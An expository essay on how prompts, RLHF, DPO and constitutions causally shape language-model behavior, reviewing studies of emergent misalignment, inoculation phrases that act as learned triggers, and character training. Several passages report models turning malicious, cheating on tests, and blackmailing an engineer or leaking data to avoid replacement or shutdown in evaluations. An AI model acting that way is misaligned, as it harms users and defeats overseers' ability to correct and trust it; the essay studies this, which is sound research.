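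Tests on prompts record only inputs and outputs, but they can show that an instruction has an effect. Internal experiments are needed to show how it has that effect. For example, two adding networks can produce the same sums in different ways, but in both of them, changing the third number from 5 to 6 changes the output from 9 to 10. The Stanford AI Lab treats giving a model an input as an intervention on the input, and a test of inputs and outputs as a causal model with two variables. Studying a mediator adds a third variable between them.

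A drug that works in a trial is a cause even before anyone studies its mechanism, though that research may explain the result and predict which patients won't benefit. The same is true of prompts, and the internal experiments depend on their effects. Stolfo and colleagues found their directions by comparing activations in runs with and without a written instruction. If the instruction hadn't changed the activations, they would have found no direction.

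A researcher might remove an internal state that seems to represent the instruction "answer in French" and find that the model still answers in French, but only when the prompt contains the instruction. In that case the instruction is still a cause of the French answer, and its effect must be reaching the output by another route.

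## Training feedback as an intervention on the weights

Unlike an instruction, training feedback changes the model's weights, so a developer who rewards concise answers in training can affect a conversation a year later, even if the prompt doesn't mention conciseness. She changes the weights indirectly. She, or somebody she pays, judges some answers, and an algorithm computes the new weights from those judgements.

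### From a judgement to new weights

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. As *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) describes it, the model writes two answers to one prompt and a human expert marks the better one. (Another model applying written principles can take the expert's place.) The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score, or reward, that accounts for the judges' choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

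P(the judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the reward and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). With equal rewards, the judge picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time.

Next, the model writes fresh answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In this causal chain, the old weights produce the sample answers, judgements of those answers shape the reward model, the reward model's scores guide the changes to the weights, and the new weights produce the later outputs.

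Developers don't simply maximize the reward, because they also want the model to stay close to where it started. For a given prompt, they look for the probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probabilities, and KL(π, π₀) is the sum over y of π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), the same kind of sum used in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if π is the same as π₀ and grows as π moves away from π₀. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how strongly training penalizes that movement.

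In *Aligning as Debiasing*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small and by then old model, to continue texts without toxic language. A setting called β controlled the penalty for moving away from the original model. A toxicity detector gave the original model's texts an average score of 0.117. Training lowered this to 0.083 with β = 0.3, and to 0.034 with no penalty (β = 0). But without the penalty, the texts' perplexity, a measure of how improbable they are as ordinary language, rose from 32 to 89.

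### How far the reward moves the probabilities

The objective has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. Adding probability to answer y changes the objective at the rate

r(y) − β × (ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1)

so this expression must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

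π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a model answers a question with A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time, and the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B. With β = 0.5, A gets 0.2 × exp(2) ≈ 1.48 and B gets 0.8 × exp(0) = 0.8, so the new probability of A is 1.48/(1.48 + 0.8), or about 65%. With β = 0.1, A gets 0.2 × exp(10) ≈ 4,405 and B still gets 0.8, so the new probability of A is above 99.9%.

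A model with β = 0.5 still gives the worse answer a third of the time because always writing A would lower the objective. The objective's value is 0.41 when the model writes A 65% of the time and 0.20 when A stays at 20%. Writing A every time gives slightly less than 0.20, because the penalty is slightly larger than the gain in reward.

Both calculations used the same judgements and starting model, so the strength of control depends partly on β, which is a setting of the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds of training, each using the previous result as its starting model, have the same solution as one round with β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.5 would therefore also bring A above 99.9%. In the paper's experiments, the two procedures reached similar scores from the reward model, but repeated rounds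 produced answers of significantly higher true quality, which the formula can't explain.

Because the formula multiplies old probabilities, an answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero probability, however high its reward. If A had started at one in a million, β = 0.5 would raise it only to about seven in a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the model settles on the best-rewarded answers among those the starting model could already produce.

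*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old probabilities as the prior and exp(reward/β) in place of the strength of the evidence. This resembles the idea that a model treats its prompt as evidence, but only in form, because the developer chooses β, whereas nobody can choose how strongly a barometer reading supports a storm.

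### What the trainer sets

One could describe feedback as an intervention on the judges' labels, on the rewards or on the weights. These differ in how well they meet Woodward's four conditions for an intervention.

A developer can set the weights from outside by loading a different weights file, which would meet every condition for an intervention. Feedback doesn't set the weights in this sense, because the new weights also depend on the old ones, the choice of prompts, the order of the examples and the random draws made during training. However, a judge's verdict can affect a later answer only through the weights, unless somebody also pastes it into the prompt.

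Labels are easier to set, since a trainer can record "A is better" regardless of what anyone thinks of A. But in ordinary training the labels come from judges who have read the model's own answers, so the model's old weights influence both the labels and its later behavior, which breaks the condition about common causes. If the model is already polite, most of the winning answers will be polite, and the model will be polite after training, perhaps no more than before. An experimenter can avoid this by training twice from the same starting model on the same pairs of answers, with the labels reversed in one run. Because training involves random draws, she would need to repeat each run a few times.

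Whether a trainer can set the reward depends on where it comes from. If a program calculates it, for example by running the model's code on some tests, the trainer can change the rule at will. A learned reward model depends on all the labels together, so changing one label shifts the rewards of many similar answers, and she can't use it to set the reward of one answer alone. Some training has no separate reward at all. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method that adjusts the weights directly from the labels. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how it works. Rearranging the solution above gives

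r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z

The judge's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the unknown Z cancels. The developer can therefore fit the model's own probabilities to the labels.

Feedback is therefore best described as an indirect intervention on what the model writes. The trainer sets the labels or a rule for the rewards, training uses these to change the weights, and the changed weights affect the model's output.

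In 2024, Xia and colleagues wrote reinforcement learning as do(L), a direct setting of the language model L, and called the reward model an instrumental variable. An instrumental variable influences a suspected cause and can affect the outcome only through it, and researchers use one when they can't set the cause itself. The reward model would also have to be free of the biases in the training text and the prompts, and Xia and colleagues concede that theirs may not be. During training, they gave more weight to examples whose reward had changed more since the start, rather than estimating an effect in the usual way. This lowered the toxicity score from 0.083 to 0.049, and two detectors not used in training also registered an improvement. The weighting might have lowered toxicity even if their causal graph is wrong. The graph includes an arrow from the prompt to the model, which is doubtful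 because a prompt doesn't change the weights.

### One judgement, many changes

The solution with exp(reward/β) treats each prompt separately. But one set of weights produces the answers to all prompts, so a developer cannot adjust the answers to one prompt without affecting the rest.

A toy model has two weights. It scores the answer "yes" by multiplying each weight by a feature of the prompt and adding the results. Prompt 1 has the features (1, 1), prompt 2 has (1, 0) and prompt 3 has (−1, 0). A judge approves of "yes" as an answer to prompt 1, and the training algorithm raises both weights by 0.5. This raises the score of "yes" by 1 for prompt 1. It also raises the score by 0.5 for prompt 2 and lowers it by 0.5 for prompt 3, although nobody has judged an answer to either.

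For real networks there is an approximate formula, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies to the first token of an answer. If the algorithm takes one training step on answer y to prompt x, the log-probabilities after another prompt x′ change by about

−η × A(x′) × K(x′, x) × G(x, y)

η is the size of the step, and G is the error, meaning how far the model's prediction for the training example was from the target. K measures how much the two prompts depend on the same weights in the same way (in the tiny model it is 2, 1 and −1 for the three prompts). A depends on what the model currently predicts for x′.

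*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a poorly applied training step that discourages one answer can also shift the model's confidence in its answers to other prompts. Developers usually want feedback to carry over to new prompts, since a model that improved only on its training prompts would be of little use, but it is hard to predict where it will do so.

### Emergent misalignment

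In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Their data consisted of 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. This method, supervised fine-tuning, makes the supplied answers more probable, so it resembles feedback from a judge who approves every answer.

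Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that judgements of the model's own answers can do the same. They used reinforcement learning to train OpenAI's o3-mini on questions from one area, which was code, health, law or car maintenance. An automatic grader rewarded accurate answers in some runs and inaccurate answers in others, which is close to the experiment with reversed labels. The researchers then tested the model with 44 prompts on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Rewarding inaccuracy in one area often led to answers that showed malice or promoted crime, although the grader had given only a score for each answer and no examples of malice to copy.

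The effect has limits. The models trained to be inaccurate also became less coherent, so Wang and colleagues had to choose versions from before they became too incoherent. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks made it more deceptive, but not broadly malicious. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers, mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

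Wang and colleagues also looked for a mediator inside the network. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and found a feature that is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. On their account, training on bad advice strengthens a character that the model had already learned from ordinary text, which also brings out the character's other habits.

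Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute this account. Before the harmful training, they recorded the model's activations on 822 test prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. The closer a prompt was, the more evil an automatic judge rated the model's answer after training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers. Distance probably predicts a single answer less well than this, because Li and colleagues averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the best correlation. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterward.

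Li and colleagues then rewrote advice as code, and code as advice, without changing the content. This cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. They also found the activation direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical-advice model became more misaligned, which is hard to reconcile with a single "evil" direction shared by all such models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the opposing view, reporting that misalignment did not re-emerge in a second pass through the data once its method had removed a small group of persona directions.

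The two accounts may be compatible. If features like the toxic persona mediate the effect, training could still strengthen them more for prompts that resemble the training data, as we would expect from the factor K in the formula.

The damage is also easy to miss because it depends on the later prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. Fewer than 0.4% of that model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, compared with 25.0% when a standing instruction told it to format the answer as Python code, as in the training data.

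Later training on good examples has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 35 small training steps on secure code removed nearly all the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues tried the same with 10,000 harmless chat examples, and their model also gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they added the Python instruction, the rate rose about tenfold to 0.41%, which is still low.

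### Inoculation prompting

The prompts used in training also affect what a model learns, even when the answers stay the same. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote the answers to short math problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 also responded to unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. The researchers then added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and trained again on the same answers. When tested without that sentence, the model wrote in English, though still often in capitals. When the added sentence called for capital letters instead, the model learned to write in Spanish but not in capitals.

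This is a clean experiment by Woodward's standards, because the starting model and the answers were the same and only the sentence differed. An instruction that is no longer in the prompt can still affect an answer if it was there while the weights were changing.

The same method works against emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it for three datasets, including the insecure code. Tan and colleagues also tried two nearly identical instructions, only one of which mentioned that the code often contained errors. Only that one worked, so the effect seems to depend on what the instruction means.

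Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, which would reduce the error G in the formula for a training step. If the instruction has already raised the probability of a Spanish answer to 0.98, training has little left to correct, so little can spread to other prompts. To test this, they first trained a model to speak Spanish whenever the prompt said "You are Bob". "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar attempt with "Alice" and capital letters worked less well.

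If the explanation is right, instructions that bring out a behavior more strongly should also inoculate against it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between these two effects in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the model cheat on programming problems before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterward. Either something else also contributes, or the instructions made cheating more likely, but not likely enough to appear. Small changes in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" was far better at preventing a model from learning to flatter users than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave".

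Inoculation can leave a model with a behavior that a trigger brings back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. After inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten trained models said this at most 1% of the time. But adding the sentence back to the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often had some effect. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) likewise treats the inoculation phrase, or a close paraphrase, as a learned trigger that could set off the behavior once the model is in use.

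Training a model on its own answers somewhat reduces the misalignment that appears when the inoculation instruction is restored. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers with the instruction restored 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

If every training prompt contains the inoculation instruction, the model gets no examples of how to answer without it. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added such examples in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. In their datasets, 95% of the answers combined a wanted trait with an unwanted one, and the prompts for these kept the instruction. The other 5% had only the wanted trait. The researchers paired these with varied ordinary prompts and repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training. In six setups, the unwanted trait appeared less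 often under ordinary prompts than after standard inoculation, and the models kept more of the wanted trait on average. The 5% must be chosen carefully, because the protection weakened substantially when examples with the unwanted trait slipped in.

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested inoculation under reinforcement learning. Without protection, this training made models misaligned almost all the time. Inoculation prompts helped, but in at least one run the misalignment still spread to prompts without the inoculation instruction. An extra stage of training beforehand, on texts covering several kinds of unsafe behavior, prevented this spread in every run, while a similar stage on texts about baking did not.

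## What written principles add to training

When people give feedback on a model's answers, their standard for what makes one answer better than another is in their heads, and a developer can only infer it from thousands of judgments. A constitution puts the standard in writing, so the developer can read and edit it. Whether those edits would change the trained model depends on how training uses the text.

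### The two stages of constitutional AI

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed the original method. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a helpful chatbot harmless without asking people to label harmful answers.

In the first stage, the chatbot responded to a prompt that invited a harmful answer, such as a request for help getting into a neighbor's wifi. The researchers then used one prewritten request to have it point out what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and another to have it rewrite the answer without those faults. They wrote 16 such pairs of requests, which served as the principles, and drew one pair at random for each of four successive revisions. They did this for 182,831 prompts, then fine-tuned a new model on the prompts and the revised answers, leaving out the criticisms and the requests.

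In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each prompt. Another model, the judge, reads both answers together with a principle, again drawn at random from 16. One principle asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities for the two answers replace human verdicts on harm, and training continues with a reward model as it would with human feedback. (People still judged helpfulness.)

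In both stages, the principle appears in the prompt of the model that revises or judges responses, but never in the prompt of the model being trained. The trained model can therefore follow a principle that has never appeared in its input.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than models trained on human feedback, and it almost never dodged a question. Some of the improvement could come from a change in what counted as a good answer rather than from the written principles. Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the human feedback came from an earlier period when workers had tended to reward evasion.

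### Changing the wording and keeping the procedure

Suppose a developer trains a model twice, with the same starting weights, prompts and number of training steps, and changes only the constitution, from c to c′. The constitution's content has an effect if

P(output | do(constitution = c)) ≠ P(output | do(constitution = c′))

For control she needs more than this. The outputs should differ in the way the two texts differ.

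Comparing a model trained with a constitution to one without that training can't show what the constitution's content adds, because the models also differ in training procedure. For example, a model might avoid flattery in 40% of tests before training and in 70% after training on a constitution that forbids flattery. If the same training with a constitution about something else had produced 60%, then 20 of the 30 points would come from the procedure and 10 from the content. The procedure includes practice on difficult questions, the style of the model that writes the training answers, and further training itself.

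The wording of a principle affects the trained model only through the revisions and verdicts it produces. If two principles produce the same revisions and verdicts, training on either will produce the same model, apart from random variation. A distinction that matters to the developer therefore has no effect on the model unless it changes some of those revisions or verdicts.

The procedure also determines how much each verdict counts. When Bai and colleagues let the judge reason step by step, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model learned to give more extreme answers. They got better results by limiting the probabilities to 40–60%. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a verdict of 98% implies a reward difference of about 3.9, and a verdict of 60% implies about 0.4, so the same principle and the same preferred answer can push the model strongly or weakly.

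### One general principle or many specific ones

Bai and colleagues tried different numbers of principles in the first stage and found no significant effect on how harmless the revised answers were. This is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because many of the 16 principles were similar. They also noticed that models trained for too long became preachy, adding phrases like "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, which suggests that wording matters, but they judged the result only by reading samples.

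Longer constitutions also contain overlapping principles. *C3AI* (2025), a framework for writing and evaluating constitutions, used a statistical method to reduce 58 of Anthropic's principles to 15 for training, and four of those 15 concern cultural sensitivity. Because of this overlap, deleting one principle might change nothing. An overall harmlessness score also wouldn't show whether any particular principle had an effect, which requires checking the model's behavior against each principle separately.

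A year after the original method, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with only one principle, which was in essence to do what is good for humanity (*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, 2023). The largest models became harmless assistants and expressed no interest in things like power, although the principle didn't mention it. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

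A short principle can work this well only because the model already associates a great deal with "good for humanity". *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the model's original training text supplies the principle's meaning, possibly with a bias toward the views that appear there most often. The developer may not discover this before people use the model. A general principle can have a large causal effect but low specificity, because the developer can use it to change what the model writes but not to choose between two conceptions of what is good for humanity.

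### Eleven constitutions in one pipeline

Character training is fine-tuning that gives a model a set of personality traits, usually with the help of a constitution. *Side Effects of Character Training*, a 2026 study, comes close to changing the text while keeping the procedure the same. It compares eleven models, each trained on a different constitution of 10 to 15 first-person statements about a trait such as humor, remorse or sarcasm. One constitution, called "misalignment", describes a character who enjoys harming people and hides it behind friendliness. All eleven models started from the same Qwen model with 7 billion weights and were trained with the same public pipeline, Open Character Training.

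In the pipeline's first stage, a stronger model answers prompts with the constitution in its prompt, and the Qwen model answers the same prompts without it. Direct preference optimization then trains the Qwen model to prefer the stronger model's answers. A second stage trains the model on its own reflections about its character, but the main comparison used the models from before that stage.

The researchers measured the traits with *EigenBench* (2025), a method in which models judge each other. A judge reads two answers to a moral dilemma, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the one that better fits a given constitution. Judges that score well themselves get more weight. The results are on a scale where 400 extra points mean a score ten times as high.

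Each of the eleven models scored higher than the original Qwen model on the constitution it was trained on. The average gain was 156 points, making the score about 2.5 times as high, and gains ranged from 15 points for goodness to 241 for sycophancy. The content of the constitution made a difference, since on the goodness constitution the model trained on it scored higher than the original and the other ten scored lower. If only the training procedure mattered, all eleven would score about the same on any one constitution.

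The side effects seem to come partly from something the ten training runs had in common, since all ten texts lowered goodness, even the one about being loving. The study suggests that developers had already trained the Qwen model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so almost any further training was likely to move it away from that. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on examples of particular values, without constitutions. Every value made the models more validating and sycophantic, and made them write more as if they were human.

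The other source is the content. The model trained on sarcasm scored 140 points above the original model on the misalignment constitution, more than the 115-point gain of the model trained on that constitution itself. None of the other nine texts had a similar effect. The link between sarcasm and misalignment didn't appear when the experimenters put the sarcasm constitution in the prompt without training on it, so it depends on the training as well as the text.

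The sarcasm result challenges one of the main arguments for constitutions. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) quotes Anthropic's researchers as arguing that people can "easily specify, inspect, and understand the principles the AI system is following". Someone inspecting the sarcasm constitution would have found fairly harmless statements about irony. They could have predicted the sarcasm from those statements, but could hardly have predicted the misalignment.

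The study is limited by its use of a single starting model, and a misaligned model may be a poor judge, including of misalignment. The pipeline also has a confound, because the winning answers differ from the losing ones both in being guided by a constitution and in coming from a stronger model. Training on any of the eleven constitutions could therefore teach the Qwen model some of the stronger model's general habits. That can't explain why the humor constitution led to more humor, but it might explain changes that all eleven models share.

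### A constitution with no values in it

Content matters much less when researchers measure something the constitutions don't mention. *Context Awareness* describes an experiment on whether character training protects a model against emergent misalignment. The experimenters took Qwen models trained on the same eleven constitutions, fine-tuned them on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and asked them questions on other subjects. An automatic judge rated 1,200 answers for each constitution on a scale from 0 to 100.

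The average rating was 80.0 without character training and between 84.6 and 85.8 with it. Training on any of the constitutions raised the average by about 5 points, while the choice of constitution changed it by at most 1.2. Even the model trained on the misalignment constitution averaged 85.1, though the judge may have missed some of the harm, since that constitution calls for harm disguised as help.

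The constitutions' effect on the rate of severely misaligned answers is less clear. The rate was 7.0% without character training, 4.4% with the humor constitution and 6.0% with the misalignment constitution. The difference between 7.0% and 6.0% is 12 answers out of 1,200, which could easily be due to chance. The experimenters also wrote a new constitution that combined goodness with statements about telling different kinds of message apart. Its rate was 3.8%, only about seven answers fewer than with humor. In a Llama model, by contrast, the sarcasm constitution made emergent misalignment much worse, so the wording mattered a good deal there.

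*Context Awareness* proposes that the pipeline trains models to distinguish kinds of message, because it applies each trait to many situations. A simpler explanation is that any extra fine-tuning makes a model harder to change afterward. Giuseppe Birardi, who worked on the experiment, has proposed a control to separate these explanations. It would run the same pipeline with a neutral constitution, pairing statements like "I read what the user writes before responding" with varied everyday prompts. A second control would fine-tune the model on varied data with no constitution. If both protected the model as well as the eleven constitutions did, the constitutions would have added nothing. If only the neutral constitution did, the pipeline's structure would explain the protection. Birardi had posted no results by 19 March 2026.

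The neutral constitution wouldn't be completely neutral, since reading before responding is a kind of conscientiousness. It would also leave the stronger model's habits in the training data. One could remove their influence from the comparison by training on the stronger model's answers to the same prompts without a constitution.

### The same examples with different reasons

Example answers rarely show the reason behind them. If a model learns to prefer cream cheese to Brie, it might be learning to like cheap things, or American things, or only cream cheese. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses this ambiguity to test what a written explanation adds. The method adds a stage before fine-tuning, in which the model trains on many generated documents that discuss its constitution. Unlike the models of 2022, these models are given text about their principles, but only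 during training.

Researchers wrote two constitutions that explained the same cheese preferences, one by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained two copies of a Llama model, each on documents about a different constitution, and then trained both on the same examples of cheese preferences. The affordability model favored more affordable items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion, while the other model took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese examples had a weaker effect.

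This is the most direct evidence that a constitution's content matters. The two models had the same training procedure and examples, and each shifted toward the preferences in its own constitution. But cheese preferences are a toy case, and neither constitution conflicted with values the model already had.

A more realistic test put models in charge of a company's email. They discovered that the company might replace them and could prevent this through harmful actions such as leaking confidential information. Training on documents about a constitution that discussed self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone reduced the rate nearly as much. However, this comparison does not separate the effect of the documents' content from the effect of extra training.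 For one of the models, the advantage over fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning also disappeared when that method had enough data.

Li, Wichers and colleagues then compared three constitutions with the same five rules. One contained only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the last divided them into many subrules and was as long as the one with explanations. The amount of training data was the same for all three. Both additions reduced harmful behavior. They also reduced a particular failure, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

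| Model | Rules only | With subrules | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

The amount of training was the same, so the differences presumably come from the content of the texts. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new constitution generally favors judgment over rules, on the grounds that rules can't anticipate every situation and judgment can adapt. The experiment gives this preference some support, especially on the misuse of rules, but a longer list of rules also helped.

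### Anthropic's claims for its constitution

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the constitution to generate training data and to rank responses, so the effect isn't literally direct. The causal claim depends on whether Claude would behave differently if the content were different.

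There is good evidence that training stored some of the text in the model's weights. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training. However, the model might be able to recite the document's principles without following them.

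In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues trained models on generated documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave well. In a test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

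These results show that the training package works, at least on this test. They don't show how much the constitution's particular content contributes, because the comparison models had no such documents, rather than documents about other values. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough.

Another of their experiments is a less direct test of the constitution's content than it first appears. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. A Claude model drafted each answer, then reread it alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. After training on the rewritten answers, Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 1% of tests of blackmail, sabotage and similar acts. When it was trained on answers that hadn't been rewritten, the rate was 19%, not far below the 22% they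 report for Sonnet 4 without this training.

The rewriting step compared each answer with the constitution and revised it a second time, so leaving the step out removed both the comparison and the second revision. The prompt used to produce the drafts also encouraged answers in line with the constitution, so the constitution influenced even the 19% result. To isolate the effect of the constitution's content, the researchers would need to keep the second revision but replace the constitution with another text or remove it.

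There is strong evidence that the reasons in a training answer matter as well as the decision. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do something harmful lowered the rate of harmful behavior only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers were generated with an added instruction to reason about ethics, which was removed before training. The AI declined every time in both sets, but it discussed its values more in the second. This fits the experiment with explained rules, though the reasons came from a short instruction and not from the constitution.

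The best evidence that changing a constitution's content changes behavior comes from Llama and Qwen models, while the evidence about Claude mostly concerns constitutional training as a whole. Together they make Anthropic's claim plausible, especially since Li, Wichers and colleagues worked with Anthropic and used similar methods. *Claude's Constitution* is more cautious a few lines later, saying that Claude's behavior "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals".

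Such a gap could arise when a model learns what the constitution says about a character named Claude without fully applying it to its own answers. Kutasov and colleagues found evidence of this in models trained on documents about the constitution, which answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently. The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave it a name other than Claude.

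## How strongly prompts control outputs

Prompts can causally affect what a model writes and still give poor control over it. They may work only in some circumstances, just as a light switch doesn't work during a power cut. Different requests may also lead to much the same output, just as a switch gives less fine control over a lamp than a dimmer does.

### Stability and specificity

Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, uses "stability" for the extent to which a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions* illustrates an unstable relation with a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. Dark skin leads to illiteracy there, but the relation would disappear if the society stopped discriminating. The instruction "answer in French" is a stable cause of French answers to the extent that it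 works regardless of the question and the length of the conversation.

Specificity is how finely different settings of a cause correspond to different values of its effect. In the ideal case, each setting goes with exactly one value, and each value with exactly one setting. Real causes seldom reach this ideal, and *What is Causal Specificity About, and What is it Good for* explains that Woodward counts a relation as more specific the closer it comes. For example, "be brief" might shorten answers in every conversation and still be unspecific if "be very brief" and "be extremely brief" produce answers of the same length.

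### Specificity in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, turned specificity into a number. They imagine someone setting the cause C at random and calculate the mutual information between C and the effect E:

I(C; E) = Σ P(c) × P(e | do(c)) × log₂(P(e | do(c)) / P(e))

The sum covers every combination of a setting c and an effect e, and P(e) is how often e occurs overall. The result is the number of bits by which learning the setting reduces uncertainty about the effect, on average.

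Suppose a coin toss decides whether a prompt asks for French or English, and the model always answers in the requested language. Before seeing the coin, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer's language, because the two are equally likely. Seeing the coin removes all of it, so the request carries 1 bit of information. If the model follows the request only 90% of the time, an observer who has seen the coin still has 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the request carries about 0.53 bits. A 10% failure rate therefore removes almost half the information, and a 50% failure rate removes all of it.

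Specificity depends on how often each prompt setting occurs, and Griffiths and colleagues stress that it isn't well defined until someone chooses those frequencies. For example, if only one prompt in ten specifies French, the language instruction carries just 0.47 bits of information about the output, even when the model always follows it. If prompts specify eight languages equally often, the instruction carries 3 bits.

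The settings must also be chosen independently of anything else that affects the output. Simoes (2024) warns that ordinary mutual information can mislead when there are confounders. In the invented log of experts and novices, the phrase "be concise" and the correctness of the answer share about 0.03 bits of information, although the phrase has no effect on accuracy. If a coin toss decided who used the phrase, the mutual information would be zero.

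Mutual information has two drawbacks as a measure of control. It doesn't measure whether the output matches the request, so a model that always answered in English when asked for French, and in French when asked for English, would score a full bit if the two requests were equally likely. It also doesn't show how many of the requested distinctions are lost. Suppose a developer can request four equally likely tones, from very casual to very formal, but the model writes only casual or formal text. The mutual information is then 1 bit, the same as for a model that always answers in the requested language, even though the four tones have been reduced to two.

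Bourrat (*Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, 2019) argues that "specificity" can mean at least two things and that most formal measures capture only one. His alternative measure adds the uncertainty about the effect given the cause to the uncertainty about the cause given the effect, so a perfect one-to-one relation scores 0. The language request, which the model always follows, scores 0. The four tone requests score 1 bit because a reader of a casual text can't tell which of two requests produced it.

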